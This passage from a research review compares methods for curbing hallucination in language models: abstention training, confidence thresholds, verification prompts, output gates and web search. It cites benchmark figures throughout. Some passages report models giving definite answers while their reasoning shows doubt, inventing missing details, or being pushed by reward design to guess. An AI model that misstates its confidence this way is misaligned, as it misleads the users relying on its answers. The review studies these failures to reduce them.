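Altinisik and colleagues also trained one model on examples that another had generated. When they trained Qwen2.5-3B on examples from Gemma-2-2B, 57.8% of its answers were right, the same as before training. In all four attempts to train a model from the Gemma or Qwen family on examples from the other family, the model barely learned to abstain. The researchers suggest that each family represents uncertainty differently inside the network.

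A mismatch in knowledge probably matters too. Gemma-2-2B also learned very little from Gemma-2-9B's examples, even though the two models belong to the same family. The larger model's examples contain confident answers to questions the smaller one cannot answer, which is close to the training that Gekhman and colleagues found harmful. Examples from the smaller model worked well for the larger one. A laboratory reusing this method should therefore expect to regenerate the data for each model.

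### When abstention did not transfer

Zhou, Jin and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *When Silence Is Golden* (2026). They studied questions about who held a role or was in a relationship at a particular time. For example, when asked who was married to the actress Anna Karina from 1966 to 1967, GPT-4o named Pierre Fabre, although she was not married then. The training set, TimeQA, supplies a document with each question, and the model should reply "No Answer" if there is no valid answer.

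They then tested the models on questions that do not involve time. SQuAD v2 has questions about short passages, HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose the best continuation of a text, and MMLU consists of exam questions. The table shows the share of unanswerable questions that two Qwen2.5 models correctly declined to answer, before and after training on the easier half of TimeQA.

| Test | 7B, before | 7B, fine-tuned on examples | 1.5B, before | 1.5B, reinforcement learning |
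|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD v2 | 13% | 69% | 83% | 1% |
| HellaSwag | 3% | 14% | 15% | 2% |
| MMLU | 7% | 17% | 8% | 3% |

After reinforcement learning, the 1.5B model hardly declined any questions. The original model had not abstained well, since it also declined over a thousand answerable SQuAD questions. Zhou and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning makes models overconfident and that abstention is hard to transfer.

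Part of the disagreement with the KARL and VeriFY results comes from how much the test tasks differ from the training tasks. KARL and VeriFY teach a model to abstain when its memory fails, and most of their tests require the same judgement about different facts. Training on TimeQA teaches a model to abstain when a document doesn't answer the question. For the fine-tuned 7B model, this skill carried over best to SQuAD, which also supplies a passage, and much less to HellaSwag and MMLU. Similarly, KARL helped least on ARC-C, the factual test least like its training questions.

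The distance between the training and test tasks doesn't explain the collapse under reinforcement learning, though. Zhou and colleagues report that the training improved abstention on the easier TimeQA questions, but that the model still seldom abstained on them. On the harder questions it rarely abstained even when the task was the same as in training, so there may have been little abstention to transfer.

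The reward is a more likely cause. It gives 1 for a correct abstention and up to 2 for a correct answer, but a wrong answer earns no less than an unnecessary abstention. Only 12.4% of the easier training questions were unanswerable, so guessing rarely scored worse than abstaining. When Zhou and colleagues raised this share to 50%, the model abstained on everything. With that mix, a model that always abstains averages 0.5 per question, and a model that always answers does better only if it averages more than 1 on the answerable half. KARL, in contrast, deducts a point for every wrong answer. The collapse is therefore better evidence against this reward and mix of questions than against reinforcement learning in general.

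### Training models to reason

Reasoning training provides another kind of transfer test, because its usual tasks, such as mathematics and coding problems, nearly always have an answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) measured its effect on questions that a model should decline to answer. The benchmark combines 20 datasets, with questions that nobody can answer, that rest on false premises or that leave out necessary information. One question asks how much prednisone to give a dog prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, without stating the dog's weight.

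Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the assistants they were fine-tuned from, Qwen2.5 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. The reasoning models abstained correctly 24% less on average. They also abstained less on mathematics problems from which the researchers had removed essential information. The models often invented the missing details, and sometimes gave a definite answer after expressing doubt in their written reasoning. Letting them reason for longer raised accuracy but generally made abstention worse.

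Kirichenko and colleagues also tested Tülu 3, a series of models saved after each stage of post-training. Post-training as a whole improved abstention on most kinds of question, but not on those with missing context. The last stage, which rewards answers that a program can verify as correct, made abstention worse. This fits Gao and colleagues' result with the simple reward, where a model that got no reward for abstaining stopped abstaining. An automatic grader judged the responses and agreed with human labels 88% of the time, so small differences between stages are uncertain.

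Later work suggests that models fail in how they respond rather than in what they detect. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally detect that a problem is unsolvable but don't say so, and proposes a way to improve their abstention. Newer models can both reason and abstain. For example, OpenAI reports that GPT-5-thinking-mini declined to answer about half of the SimpleQA questions. But SimpleQA tests facts the model doesn't know, so this result doesn't show whether the model would ask for the dog's weight.

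### Comparing methods at the same answer rate

Most of these comparisons don't show which model is better at choosing what to withhold, a flaw that *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang et al., October 2026) identifies. Suppose one model answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while another answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. Across all questions, the first has a much lower wrong-answer share and the second has much higher accuracy. But the second might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about.

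Zhang and colleagues therefore compare methods at the same answer rate, c, and measure the error rate among the answers given, r. Their baseline is a model that answers every question, plus a separate confidence score that withholds answers below a threshold. Moving the threshold sets the answer rate to match any abstention-trained model. They then split the error rate into parts:

r = r₀/c − G_ans − ((1 − c)/c) × G_dis

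Here r₀ is the original model's error rate when it answers everything. G_ans is the number of wrong answers the method corrected minus the number of right answers it made wrong, divided by the number of answers given. G_dis is the share of unanswered questions that the original model would have got wrong.

After TruthRL training, Qwen2.5-7B answered 72.7% of TriviaQA questions, and 16.2% of those answers were wrong. The original model with a threshold got 22.1% of its answers wrong at the same answer rate. TruthRL's G_ans was 6.1 points, which accounts for the whole difference. TruthRL was slightly worse at choosing which questions to leave unanswered, as 86.2% of those would have been answered wrongly, compared with 86.8% for the threshold.

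The results followed the same pattern across three models and three sets of questions. Zhang and colleagues also trained the models for accuracy alone and then added a threshold. The table shows the average error rate among answers given, using confidence scores from a probe. UCPO is a variant of TruthRL that adjusts its rewards during training.

| Answer rate matched to | Abstention-trained model | Original model with threshold | Accuracy-trained model with threshold |
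|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

R-Tuning and UCPO did worse than withholding the original model's least confident answers. TruthRL still showed a gain over this baseline, but the gain came from answering better. Training for accuracy and adding a confidence threshold did about as well as TruthRL, whose small average advantage came entirely from one of the three models, Qwen3-8B. The threshold also lets an operator choose how cautious the system is, whereas changing TruthRL's reward for abstaining usually moved its answer rate by less than 5 points.

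These results don't show whether a threshold transfers better than a trained behaviour, because Zhang and colleagues trained and tested each model on the same set of questions and fitted the probe to that set too. A probe fitted to trivia may rank biomedical answers badly.

The rule can be partly applied to KARL's published figures. On BioASQ, KARL answered 67% of the questions and got 57.7% of all questions right, while the original model answered nearly all of them and got 55.8% right. Withholding answers can't add correct ones, so no threshold on the original model could reach 57.7%, and KARL must have improved some of the answers. The model trained on the simple reward is a harder comparison, because it got 66% of BioASQ right without abstaining. A good threshold on that model might match or beat KARL, but Gao and colleagues didn't test one.

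The transfer tests of abstention training also leave out long answers and models with more than 9 billion parameters. Most of the questions are short and have a single correct answer. Gao and colleagues say that their three-way reward is less suited to long answers, which can contain both true and false claims. None of these experiments tests whether a model trained to decline a question about someone's birthday would also leave the birth date out of that person's biography.

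## Prompts and checking steps added to an unchanged model

An operator who can't retrain a model can still change its instructions, check its drafts or block some of its answers. Unlike abstention training, some of these methods work on long answers claim by claim, so they could drop a doubtful birth date from a biography and keep the rest. They are easy to test, because researchers can run the same model with and without the addition. It is less clear whether a prompt or threshold that works in one test will work on another model or another kind of question.

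### How the methods work

The simplest method is to instruct the model to abstain when unsure. The prompt can simply ask it to say "I don't know", or it can give a scoring rule like Kalai and colleagues', which deducts 3 points for a wrong answer when the confidence threshold is 75%. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) tests such rules on open models, including a version that gives 1 point for a right answer, 0.75 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer. The threshold is still 75%, so a model that abstains on different questions under the two rules may be reacting to their wording instead of applying them.

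Chain-of-verification makes a model check its own draft. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, describe four steps:

1. The model drafts an answer.
2. It writes questions that would test the draft's claims.
3. It answers those questions.
4. It rewrites the draft in the light of its answers.

In the paper's example, a model asked for politicians born in New York lists Hillary Clinton. It then answers a separate question about where she was born with Chicago, and the final list leaves her out. In the "factored" version of the method, the model answers each question in a fresh prompt that doesn't include the draft, because models tend to repeat their own mistakes when the prompt contains them.

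A gate is a separate program that decides whether the user sees an answer. Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, builds one from three measurements between 0 and 1. A is the share of three sampled answers that agree with the most common one. P is the overlap between the model's answers to the original question and to a reworded version. C is the share of the answer's content words that appear in the supplied document, and it is zero if there is no document. The gate combines them into a support deficit:

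S = 1 − (A + P + C)/3

The gate blocks an answer if the deficit S is above 0.55. DeepSeek-V3's three attempts at Adam Kalai's birthday show how this could help where an instruction failed. The three dates all differed, so A would be 1/3, and with no document, C would be 0. Even if P were 1, S would be 0.56 and the gate would block the answer.

### An instruction and a gate on the same questions

Hintsanen tested an instruction and the gate, separately and together, on three older OpenAI models. The first test had 50 handwritten items, ten of which came with a document that contained the answer. In the other 40, the right response was to abstain, because the document lacked the answer, two documents contradicted each other, or the prompt required a confident answer to an unanswerable question. The second test used 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, without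 documents. The table shows the percentage of responses that Hintsanen counted as hallucinations.

| Test and model | No addition | Instruction | Gate | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 items: GPT-4o | 30 | 0 | 18 | 0 |
| 50 items: GPT-4o-mini | 38 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| 50 items: GPT-3.5-turbo | 50 | 6 | 24 | 4 |
| 100 questions: GPT-4o | 100 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 100 questions: GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
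| 100 questions: GPT-3.5-turbo | 100 | 38 | 0 | 0 |

On the 50 items, the instruction accounted for nearly all of the reduction, although Hintsanen concludes that getting close to zero required both the instruction and the gate. Adding the gate to the instruction changed the total by one answer, from GPT-3.5-turbo, and the two stronger models reached zero with the instruction alone.

With the instruction, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini each declined one of the ten answerable questions. Hintsanen reports this as 10% needless abstention, but one case in ten is compatible with a true rate from under 1% to about 45%. The gate alone blocked none of the ten questions.

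The second test gives better evidence that an instruction may not transfer. GPT-3.5-turbo abstained on only 62 of the 100 questions, while the other two models abstained on all of them. In the first test, the same instruction had made GPT-3.5-turbo abstain on 38 of the 40 items that called for abstention. The instruction's effect therefore depended on the questions as well as on the model, perhaps because a model can readily produce an answer to a question about a common misconception even without a document.

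Hintsanen counted every answer in the second test as a hallucination because no evidence accompanied the question, although the models may have known many of the answers. These percentages therefore show whether a system declines to answer without evidence, not how often it makes false statements. That behaviour is desirable in a tool that should answer only from supplied documents, but not in a general assistant.

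The gate's near-perfect record in that test is also partly due to its formula. Without a document, it blocks every answer for which all three samples disagree. An answer passes only if P is at least 0.68 when two samples agree, or at least 0.35 when all three agree. The gate would be just as strict on questions that the model can answer correctly from memory. Its perfect score on answerable questions comes from ten questions with the answer in the document, so an operator who used the gate for recall questions would probably have to relax these rules.

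When two documents contradicted each other, the gate alone let through seven of ten answers from both GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. The models had consistently followed one document, and the gate cannot distinguish that from a well-supported answer. The lowest values among these answers were 0.67 for A, 0.46 for P and 0.26 for C. Even an answer with all three would have a deficit of 0.54, just under the threshold. Sampling in general has this weakness. Huang (2026), in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, a review of 116 works, points out that a model can consistently repeat a memorised misconception, so agreement between its samples is not independent evidence.

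Differences of one or two answers in the table may be chance. The combined system blocks an answer if either the instruction or the gate would block it, so adding the gate should never let more answers through. But GPT-4o-mini answered two of the 100 questions with both in place and none with the instruction alone, presumably because the model generated new responses each time. The gate's contribution on the 50 items was one answer, which is no larger than this difference. Hintsanen tried only one wording of the instruction. The combined system makes about 22 calls to the model per question.

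Kalai and colleagues' consistency check is a simpler gate that has had a larger test on newer models. It raised the scores of four frontier models when the scoring penalised wrong answers. Altinisik and colleagues' sampling check nearly matched their trained method. Disagreement between samples thus seems to be a useful warning sign on several models, at least for short questions.

The threshold transfers less well to new kinds of questions than the signal does. Developers can calibrate the threshold on examples with known answers. In conformal factuality, one of the methods that Huang reviews, the system splits a draft into claims, scores the uncertainty of each and drops the least reliable, so it could withhold a date and keep a location. The method guarantees a chosen level of reliability on average, but only if the new questions come from the same distribution as the calibration examples.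 A threshold set on trivia therefore has no such guarantee for medical questions. Even when the guarantee holds, the remaining answer may not be informative.

### Correcting a claim or leaving it out

A gate can only withhold answers, and Hintsanen's instruction had much the same effect. It raised GPT-4o-mini's abstentions from 42% to 82% of the 50 items, and the model gave one fewer right answer. Results like this support the view that prompts make a model more cautious but not better informed. That view may not hold for checking steps, because the model rewrites its draft and could replace a wrong claim with a right one.

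Dhuliawala and colleagues tested chain-of-verification on Llama 65B, an early base model from Meta, using a few worked examples in the prompt. When asked to list people by profession and birthplace, the model without checking gave an average of 0.59 right names and 2.95 wrong ones per question. With the factored version of chain-of-verification, it gave 0.38 and 0.79, so checking removed about 73% of the wrong names but also 36% of the right ones. On a harder set of lists, the average number of right answers fell only slightly, from 0.55 to 0.52.

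Biographies improved in a similar way. The most thorough version of the method, which adds a separate comparison between the draft and the verification answers, raised the FactScore from 55.9% to 71.4%, while the average number of claims fell from 16.6 to 12.3. These figures imply that supported claims per biography fell from roughly 9.3 to 8.8 and unsupported claims from about 7.3 to 3.5. The biographies became more reliable mainly because the model left out doubtful claims, which is still better than declining to write the biographies.

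The clearest sign of correction comes from MultiSpanQA, whose questions each have several answers, such as who invented the printing press and in what year. Without any documents, the model found 46% of the correct answers, up from 38%, and 50% of the answers it gave were right, up from 40%. Deleting claims can't increase the number of correct answers found, so caution doesn't explain the first gain. The longer worked examples in the prompt might have contributed. But the model found only 42% when it could see its draft while checking, which is consistent with independent checking also helping.

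Such corrections are possible because a model can get a fact wrong in a longer answer even when it has stored that fact. Only about 17% of the names in Llama's lists were right, yet it answered about 70% of the verification questions about individual names correctly. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues found similar disagreements between short and long answers, and Calderon and colleagues found that thinking helped models recall stored facts. A checking step may therefore generalise to many subjects, provided the model has stored the relevant facts.

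A self-check adds no new facts because the model uses the same memory for both passes. Huang argues that the value of a revision depends on what information the second pass has that the first lacked. On very rare facts, Perplexity AI, a system with web search, still did better than Llama with chain-of-verification. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that in specialised fields such as engineering, a model may confirm its own wrong answer. Huang also reports that earlier tests on reasoning tasks found that a second attempt without outside feedback can preserve errors or introduce new ones.

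Checking a draft against outside evidence can supply missing facts, but the revision can also change what the draft was meant to say. Huang compares two editing systems that revised the same drafts using the same retrieved evidence. On Natural Questions, one raised the score for support from sources by 12.9 points but preserved the draft's full intent in only 16% of cases. The other, RARR, raised the score by 8.0 points and preserved the intent in 90%. The first system would rank higher if the two were judged only on support from sources.

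The wording of the check also matters. On the harder lists, Dhuliawala and colleagues got better results from open questions than from yes/no questions, and noticed that ChatGPT tended to agree with a stated fact whether or not it was true. A direct question can still help with invented concepts. *PhantomBench* (2026) reports that models hallucinated in 33.4% of responses when asked what a non-existent concept meant, but in 16.2% when asked whether it existed. A checking step that asks about existence first might catch some of these hallucinations. It would also need testing on real concepts, because the models that most often abstained on invented concepts also tended to abstain more on real ones.

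### The same prompt on another model

Dhuliawala and colleagues' results come from one base model released in 2023. Newer reasoning models may already check some of their claims before they answer, in which case the extra steps would help them less. There is more direct evidence about how well instructions work on newer models, and much of it is discouraging.

*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) tested 11 frontier models on school mathematics problems, medical exam questions and difficult science questions. The researchers let the models abstain, told them how many points they would lose for a wrong answer and asked them to maximise their expected score. As the penalty rose from 1 to 100 points, abstention stayed near zero and the share of wrong answers hardly changed. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure. Such confidence may be reasonable in school mathematics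 but is much harder to justify on the science questions.

Telling models to use their stated confidence to decide whether to answer doesn't seem to help. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports almost identical abstention rates with and without a sentence giving this instruction. On difficult benchmarks, the models' average scores became negative as the penalty for wrong answers rose, so they would have done better by never answering.

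These failures contrast with Hintsanen's results, where one instruction removed nearly all unsupported answers. This may be because the prompt in most of Hintsanen's items showed whether the evidence was missing or contradictory, whereas a penalty for wrong answers requires the model to judge its own memory or reasoning. If this is the reason, an instruction to answer only from supplied documents should transfer better than an instruction to abstain when unsure. Prompts can remove caution more easily than they add it, as when Kalai and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to guess.

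Some failures do come from the prompt's wording. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), models had to choose one of four answers, or ask for help if their confidence was below a stated threshold. The prompt used for GPT-4o had little effect on Google's Gemma 3 27B, which asked for help on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. Above that, the rate rose only to 34.4%.

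The researchers then tried 20 other wordings on Gemma. At a threshold of 100%, which no answer can exceed, 13 of the 20 made the model ask for help more than 80% of the time. Gemma could therefore follow such an instruction when it was suitably worded. But a prompt chosen for producing many abstentions doesn't necessarily produce them on the right questions, so an operator also has to check which answers the model withholds.

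Giving models the option to abstain isn't reliable either. *CLEAR* (2026) tested 17 models on three sets of medical questions and found that adding "I don't know" to the possible answers had inconsistent effects on hallucination and abstention rates across models and datasets. But asking the models to reason step by step improved abstention in most of them.

Step-by-step prompting has a mixed record elsewhere. *Survey and analysis of hallucinations in large language models* reports a hallucination rate of 18.1% with such prompts and 38.3% with vague ones, across a group of older open models. Some of that gap may come from replacing a vague request with a clear one. *PRISM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models and found no consistent gain from step-by-step explanations. When Dhuliawala and colleagues asked Llama 2 70B Chat for lists of people, adding "Let's think step by step"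 raised the number of wrong names from 3.9 to 8.9 per question, while right names rose only from 0.55 to 0.75.

Wu and colleagues separate errors of knowledge, reasoning and instruction-following, which helps explain why a prompt may work on one test and fail on another. Changing the number of worked examples in the prompt made little difference, and none of the changes they tried, including two kinds of further training, produced a stable improvement across the different types of error.

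A prompt can also become less useful when an operator upgrades the model. In *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions*, Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig (2026) gave the same prompts to older and newer models on 195 programming tasks. Adding two worked examples increased the number of tasks solved by about 10% for GPT-3.5-Turbo but only about 3% for GPT-4o. Asking for step-by-step reasoning increased the number by about 10% for Mistral-7B and reduced it by about 4% for Mistral-Large. An upgrade can also make a prompt more useful, as worked examples slightly hurt Qwen2 7B but helped its successor, Qwen2.5 7B.

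This experiment measured working code, not hallucination, and the changes are small. The 10% gain for GPT-3.5-Turbo is about eight more solved tasks. Mistral-Large has 123 billion parameters, so it differs from Mistral-7B greatly in size as well as in generation. The results from Rudyk and colleagues still give operators good reason to retest a prompt after each upgrade, because neither its benefit nor its harm carried over reliably.

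The new test has to cover more than the fault the prompt is meant to fix. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) examines how six models' advice on quitting smoking varied with the user's apparent identity, and tries a prompt meant to give everyone the same basic facts. The prompt worked on most measures in most models. On Grok 4.3, it narrowed the difference in facts between age groups from 0.69 to 0.29 but lowered the number of facts overall. Grok's answers had been long and full of facts, and the prompt made the model compress them too much.

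## Retrieval and web search switched on and off

Retrieval adds outside text to the prompt, so it can supply facts the model never learned, whereas a model checking its own draft can use only what it already stores. Researchers can switch retrieval on and off as easily as a prompt, but it involves several steps, and a gain measured with one search tool, document collection and model may not appear with a different combination.

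### From a question to a sourced answer

Suppose a user asks for the dimensions of *Surface 6*, a little-known artwork by Abir Karmakar. A system with web search typically goes through five steps, and an error can enter at each of them:

1. Query: the model decides whether to search and chooses the search terms. It may answer from memory instead, or search for the artist without naming the work.
2. Search: a search engine returns a list of candidate pages. The gallery's page may be missing from the list, or two pages may give different dimensions.
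3. Selection: the system picks a few pages, and often a few passages from each, for the model to read. It may pick a page about another work by the same artist, or cut off the table that contains the measurements.
4. Reading: the model looks for the answer in the selected text. It may take the height of the next work in the table.
5. Answer: the model writes its reply and cites its sources. It may add a detail from memory that the page doesn't contain, or attach the citation to the wrong page.

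When a model accurately reports the wrong page, its answer agrees with the document, so it makes no source error, but the user still gets a false answer. A better search engine might fix this, but training the model to follow documents more closely would not.

*SEALQA* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tests the search and selection steps with questions for which web search returns conflicting, noisy or unhelpful results. The main set targets questions that strong models without reasoning training, such as GPT-4.1, answer with near-zero accuracy. Because the researchers chose the questions for their difficulty, these scores do not show how often search fails in ordinary use.

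### The same conversations with and without search

In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) tested two commercial models with and without web search in three-turn conversations. The benchmark has 950 opening questions, with 250 each about legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 about coding. One medical question is about how protein kinase inhibitors work in cancer treatment. A second language model plays the user and asks the follow-up questions. Every prompt outside coding includes an instruction to cite a source for each factual claim.

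An automatic judge then extracts individual claims and checks each for two faults, either of which makes it a hallucination. A reference error means the judge cannot find the cited source, or the details of the citation don't match it. A content error means the source does not fully support the claim. In one content error, a model cited the SimpleQA paper for the statement that the test covers time-sensitive knowledge. The paper exists, but the test's questions have answers that do not change over time.

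For coding, the judge checks each reply for invented packages, imports and functions, and counts the whole reply as a hallucination if it finds even one. To limit costs, Fan and colleagues ran 100 opening questions in each of the other three fields and sampled up to five claims per reply, giving at most 1,500 claims per model and field. They ran all 200 coding conversations. The table gives the percentage of claims, or of replies for coding, that the judge counted as hallucinations.

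| Field | Claude Opus 4.5, search off | Search on | GPT-5.2 Thinking, search off | Search on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8 | 33.0 | 33.5 | 35.6 |
| Research questions | 84.0 | 29.6 | 75.3 | 52.6 |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6 | 29.2 | 74.0 | 48.8 |
| Coding | 25.7 | 29.0 | 32.2 | 15.8 |
| Average | 60.0 | 30.2 | 53.8 | 38.2 |

Web search halved the average hallucination rate for Opus and cut it by 29% for GPT-5.2 Thinking, but the effect varied widely by field. Both models improved greatly on research and medical questions. Only Opus improved on legal questions, by 12 points, and only GPT-5.2 Thinking improved on coding, by 16 points.

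The two increases in the table, of 2.1 and 3.3 points, could easily be chance. Each is about 1.2 or 1.3 standard errors even when every claim or reply is treated as independent, and claims from the same conversation are not independent. The table therefore gives little evidence that search made either model worse in these fields, and none that it helped.

The table also compares two models with and without search, and it shows that the effect of search depends on the model. GPT-5.2 Thinking was the more reliable model without search but the less reliable with it. AA-Omniscience allows no search, so its rankings may be a poor guide to which model will do better in a product that has it.

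Opus's larger gain could come from better reading or from its search tool, since each model used its own developer's tool. Fan and colleagues noticed that Claude cited more encyclopedic sources, while GPT more often found research papers. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the search results, so GPT may have found more authoritative sources but been unable to read them.

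These rates measure how well citations support claims, not how often the claims are false. A true claim counts as a hallucination if its citation is wrong, and a false claim passes if the cited page contains the same mistake. Without search, the models had to cite from memory, and Smith and colleagues found that even very large models have difficulty doing this. Some of the improvement must therefore come from better citations rather than fewer false statements, and users who don't ask for citations would probably see a smaller gain.

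Judging up to five claims from each reply keeps long replies from dominating the results, but it doesn't measure how much useful information a reply contains. If search led a model to make vaguer claims that are easier to support, its hallucination rate would fall for that reason too.

The judge's mistakes could obscure a difference of a few points, but they are unlikely to have produced the 54-point fall for Opus on research questions. Its verdicts matched the consensus of two human annotators for 97.0% of references and 87.9% of content, while the annotators agreed with each other on content 92.5% of the time. This check covered only about 120 claims from ten replies on research questions.

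In every field except coding, hallucination rates tended to rise in later turns of a conversation, an effect that single-question tests cannot detect. Fan and colleagues argue that a model starts to build on its own earlier mistakes. Among models running without search, they found that 4–20% of the incorrect references from the first turn reappeared later. Search might prevent these repeats by preventing the first bad reference, but the published averages don't separate this benefit from its other benefits.

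### Invented sources and unsupported claims

Search reduced both reference errors and content errors on research questions. Opus's reference errors fell from 38.6% to 7.0% of claims, a drop of 31.6 percentage points or 82%. Its content errors fell from 83.9% to 29.5%, a drop of 54.4 points or 65%. Content errors fell by far more in percentage points, so the statement in The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* that they "fell much less" than reference errors is true only in relative terms.

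For GPT-5.2 Thinking, reference errors fell by 21.7 points (77%) and content errors by 22.2 points (30%). Much of the fall in content errors is the same improvement counted twice, because a source that doesn't exist can't support a claim. The last row below is the overall hallucination rate minus the reference errors, which leaves the claims that cite a real source correctly but are not supported by it.

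| Share of claims, research questions | Opus 4.5, search off | Search on | GPT-5.2 Thinking, search off | Search on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference errors | 38.6% | 7.0% | 28.1% | 6.4% |
| Content errors | 83.9% | 29.5% | 73.8% | 51.6% |
| Correct reference, unsupported claim | 45.4% | 22.6% | 47.2% | 46.2% |

With search, GPT-5.2 Thinking made about as many unsupported claims about real sources as without it. Nearly all of its net improvement came from fewer bad references. Search may still have affected the content, because the model cited real sources more often and the unsupported share of claims with a correct reference fell from 66% to 49%. For Opus, that share fell from 74% to 24%.

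Search changed the type of error. More than half of GPT-5.2 Thinking's claims were still hallucinations with search on, but checking only whether the citations were real would find a fault in about 6% of claims and make the problem look nearly solved. The remaining errors are harder to notice because the reader has to open the paper and find the relevant passage. The two annotators needed about ten hours to judge their 120 claims.

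If unreadable PDFs caused many of these errors, fixing them may take a better tool rather than a better model. Fan and colleagues' judge can download PDFs and extract their text, so it could often read evidence that the model it was judging couldn't. Fan and colleagues didn't give the models the same ability, so it is unclear how much of the 46% would disappear if they had.

### Search compared with a larger model

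Fan and colleagues also tested smaller models from the same families, all with search off. The figures are again percentages of claims, except for coding, where they are percentages of replies.

| Field | GPT-5-nano | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 77.3 | 63.5 | 52.8 | 67.1 | 51.8 | 44.8 |
| Research questions | 96.9 | 92.6 | 91.1 | 92.9 | 87.3 | 84.0 |
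| Medical guidelines | 95.3 | 92.7 | 92.8 | 95.7 | 86.1 | 85.6 |
| Coding | 71.0 | 54.7 | 50.3 | 62.5 | 37.2 | 25.7 |
| Average | 85.1 | 75.9 | 71.8 | 79.5 | 65.6 | 60.0 |

Larger models hallucinated less on average in both families, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (61.9%) also hallucinated less than the smaller Gemini 3 Flash (69.5%). The gain from size was largest in the fields where search helped Opus least. From Haiku to Opus, the rate fell by 37 points on coding and 22 on legal cases. It fell by only 9 points on research and 10 on medical guidelines, whereas switching search on for Opus cut it by more than 50 points in both fields.

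One plausible explanation is that training text repeats the names of common functions and leading cases many times, while the details of a particular paper or guideline may appear only in the document itself. A larger model can store more of the repeated material, but it has to read a rarely discussed document to report its details reliably. Fan and colleagues offer a similar explanation for why content errors outnumber reference errors. These models may also differ in training data and post-training, so size may not be the only reason their results differ.

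On legal questions, reasoning also lowered GPT-5.2's rate without search, from 46.4% with reasoning off to 33.5% at the medium setting and 25.7% at the high setting. The rate at the high setting was lower than either model's rate with search. Adding search at the medium setting brought no further improvement. More reasoning didn't always help, since the low setting did better than the medium one.

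In the results published in February 2026, the two configurations with search had the lowest hallucination rates, at 30.2% and 38.2%. The best model without search was GPT-5.2 Thinking, at 53.8%, and open models such as Kimi K2 Thinking (80.1%) and GLM-4.7 (77.1%) did much worse. But Fan and colleagues tested no open model with search, and they left out Gemini's search because their judge couldn't open the links it returned. The ranking therefore partly reflects which models had search.

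### When the documents do not contain the answer

Search can also return text that is relevant to a question without answering it. *Sufficient Context* (2024), a study from Google, separates two reasons why a system with retrieval may fail: the documents lack the necessary information, or the model doesn't use the information they contain. A language model first labels whether the documents for each question are sufficient to infer the answer. A second step grades each response as correct, an abstention or a hallucination, and counts an empty reply or any version of "I don't know" as an abstention.

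The study found that models gave wrong answers more often when they received inadequate documents. A model that would abstain without a document may instead answer with a plausible name or date from a partly relevant one.

Whether retrieval lowers the wrong-answer share therefore depends on how often the documents are sufficient. Let s be the share of questions with sufficient documents, w₁ the wrong-answer share on those questions, and w₀ the wrong-answer share on the others. The total is:

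W = s × w₁ + (1 − s) × w₀

Retrieval could reduce a model's wrong answers with one document collection and increase them with another. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model answers 26% of questions wrongly without documents. With retrieval, it answers 5% wrongly when the documents are sufficient and 60% wrongly when they are not. If the documents are sufficient for 90% of the questions, the share of wrong answers falls to 10.5%. If they are sufficient for only half, it rises to 32.5%. In this example, retrieval reduces wrong answers only if the documents are sufficient for more than about 62% of the questions.

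A newer experiment from Fan and colleagues points to a similar weakness in models working from memory. They asked 350 short questions, some about real but obscure items, such as papers with fewer than 50 citations, and others about invented ones, such as a mountain called Everbriar. Models hallucinated more often on the obscure items and abstained more often on the invented ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that a model has seen traces of an obscure item in training, enough to encourage a guess but not to get it right. By analogy, a partly relevant document might have the same effect, but the experiment didn't supply any documents.

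The result also affects when a model should search. If a model searches only when it detects a gap in its knowledge, it may search for Everbriar, which doesn't exist, but answer from memory about a real painting, where a search would help. Some of the errors in models pre-trained with an external store also occurred because the models didn't look anything up. Forcing a search on every factual question would avoid this, but would create more cases in which the documents are insufficient.

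### Commercial legal research tools

A company that sells a specialised product can choose its own documents instead of relying on the open web. Several legal publishers advertised this as a way to eliminate or avoid hallucinations, and LexisNexis promised "hallucination-free" citations. Magesh and Surani (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested these claims in what they describe as the first preregistered evaluation of such tools, meaning they fixed their plan before collecting results. They found that the tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time, less often than GPT-4, the general-purpose chatbot used for comparison.

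The comparison with GPT-4 doesn't isolate the effect of retrieval, because the products are closed and outsiders can't run the same underlying model without the legal database. A lower hallucination rate could come from the retrieved documents, the model, its instructions or more frequent refusals to answer.

The newer HalluHard took about 200 of its 250 legal questions from Magesh and Surani's set. In 2026, with general web search, 33.0% of the claims from Opus 4.5 and 35.6% of those from GPT-5.2 Thinking were hallucinations. HalluHard counts single claims, and its judge rejects a legal citation if any stated detail is wrong, including the year, the court or the page, so these rates don't show that the models are no better than the legal tools of 2024. They do show that legal citations are still not safe to use unchecked, even with stronger models and web access.

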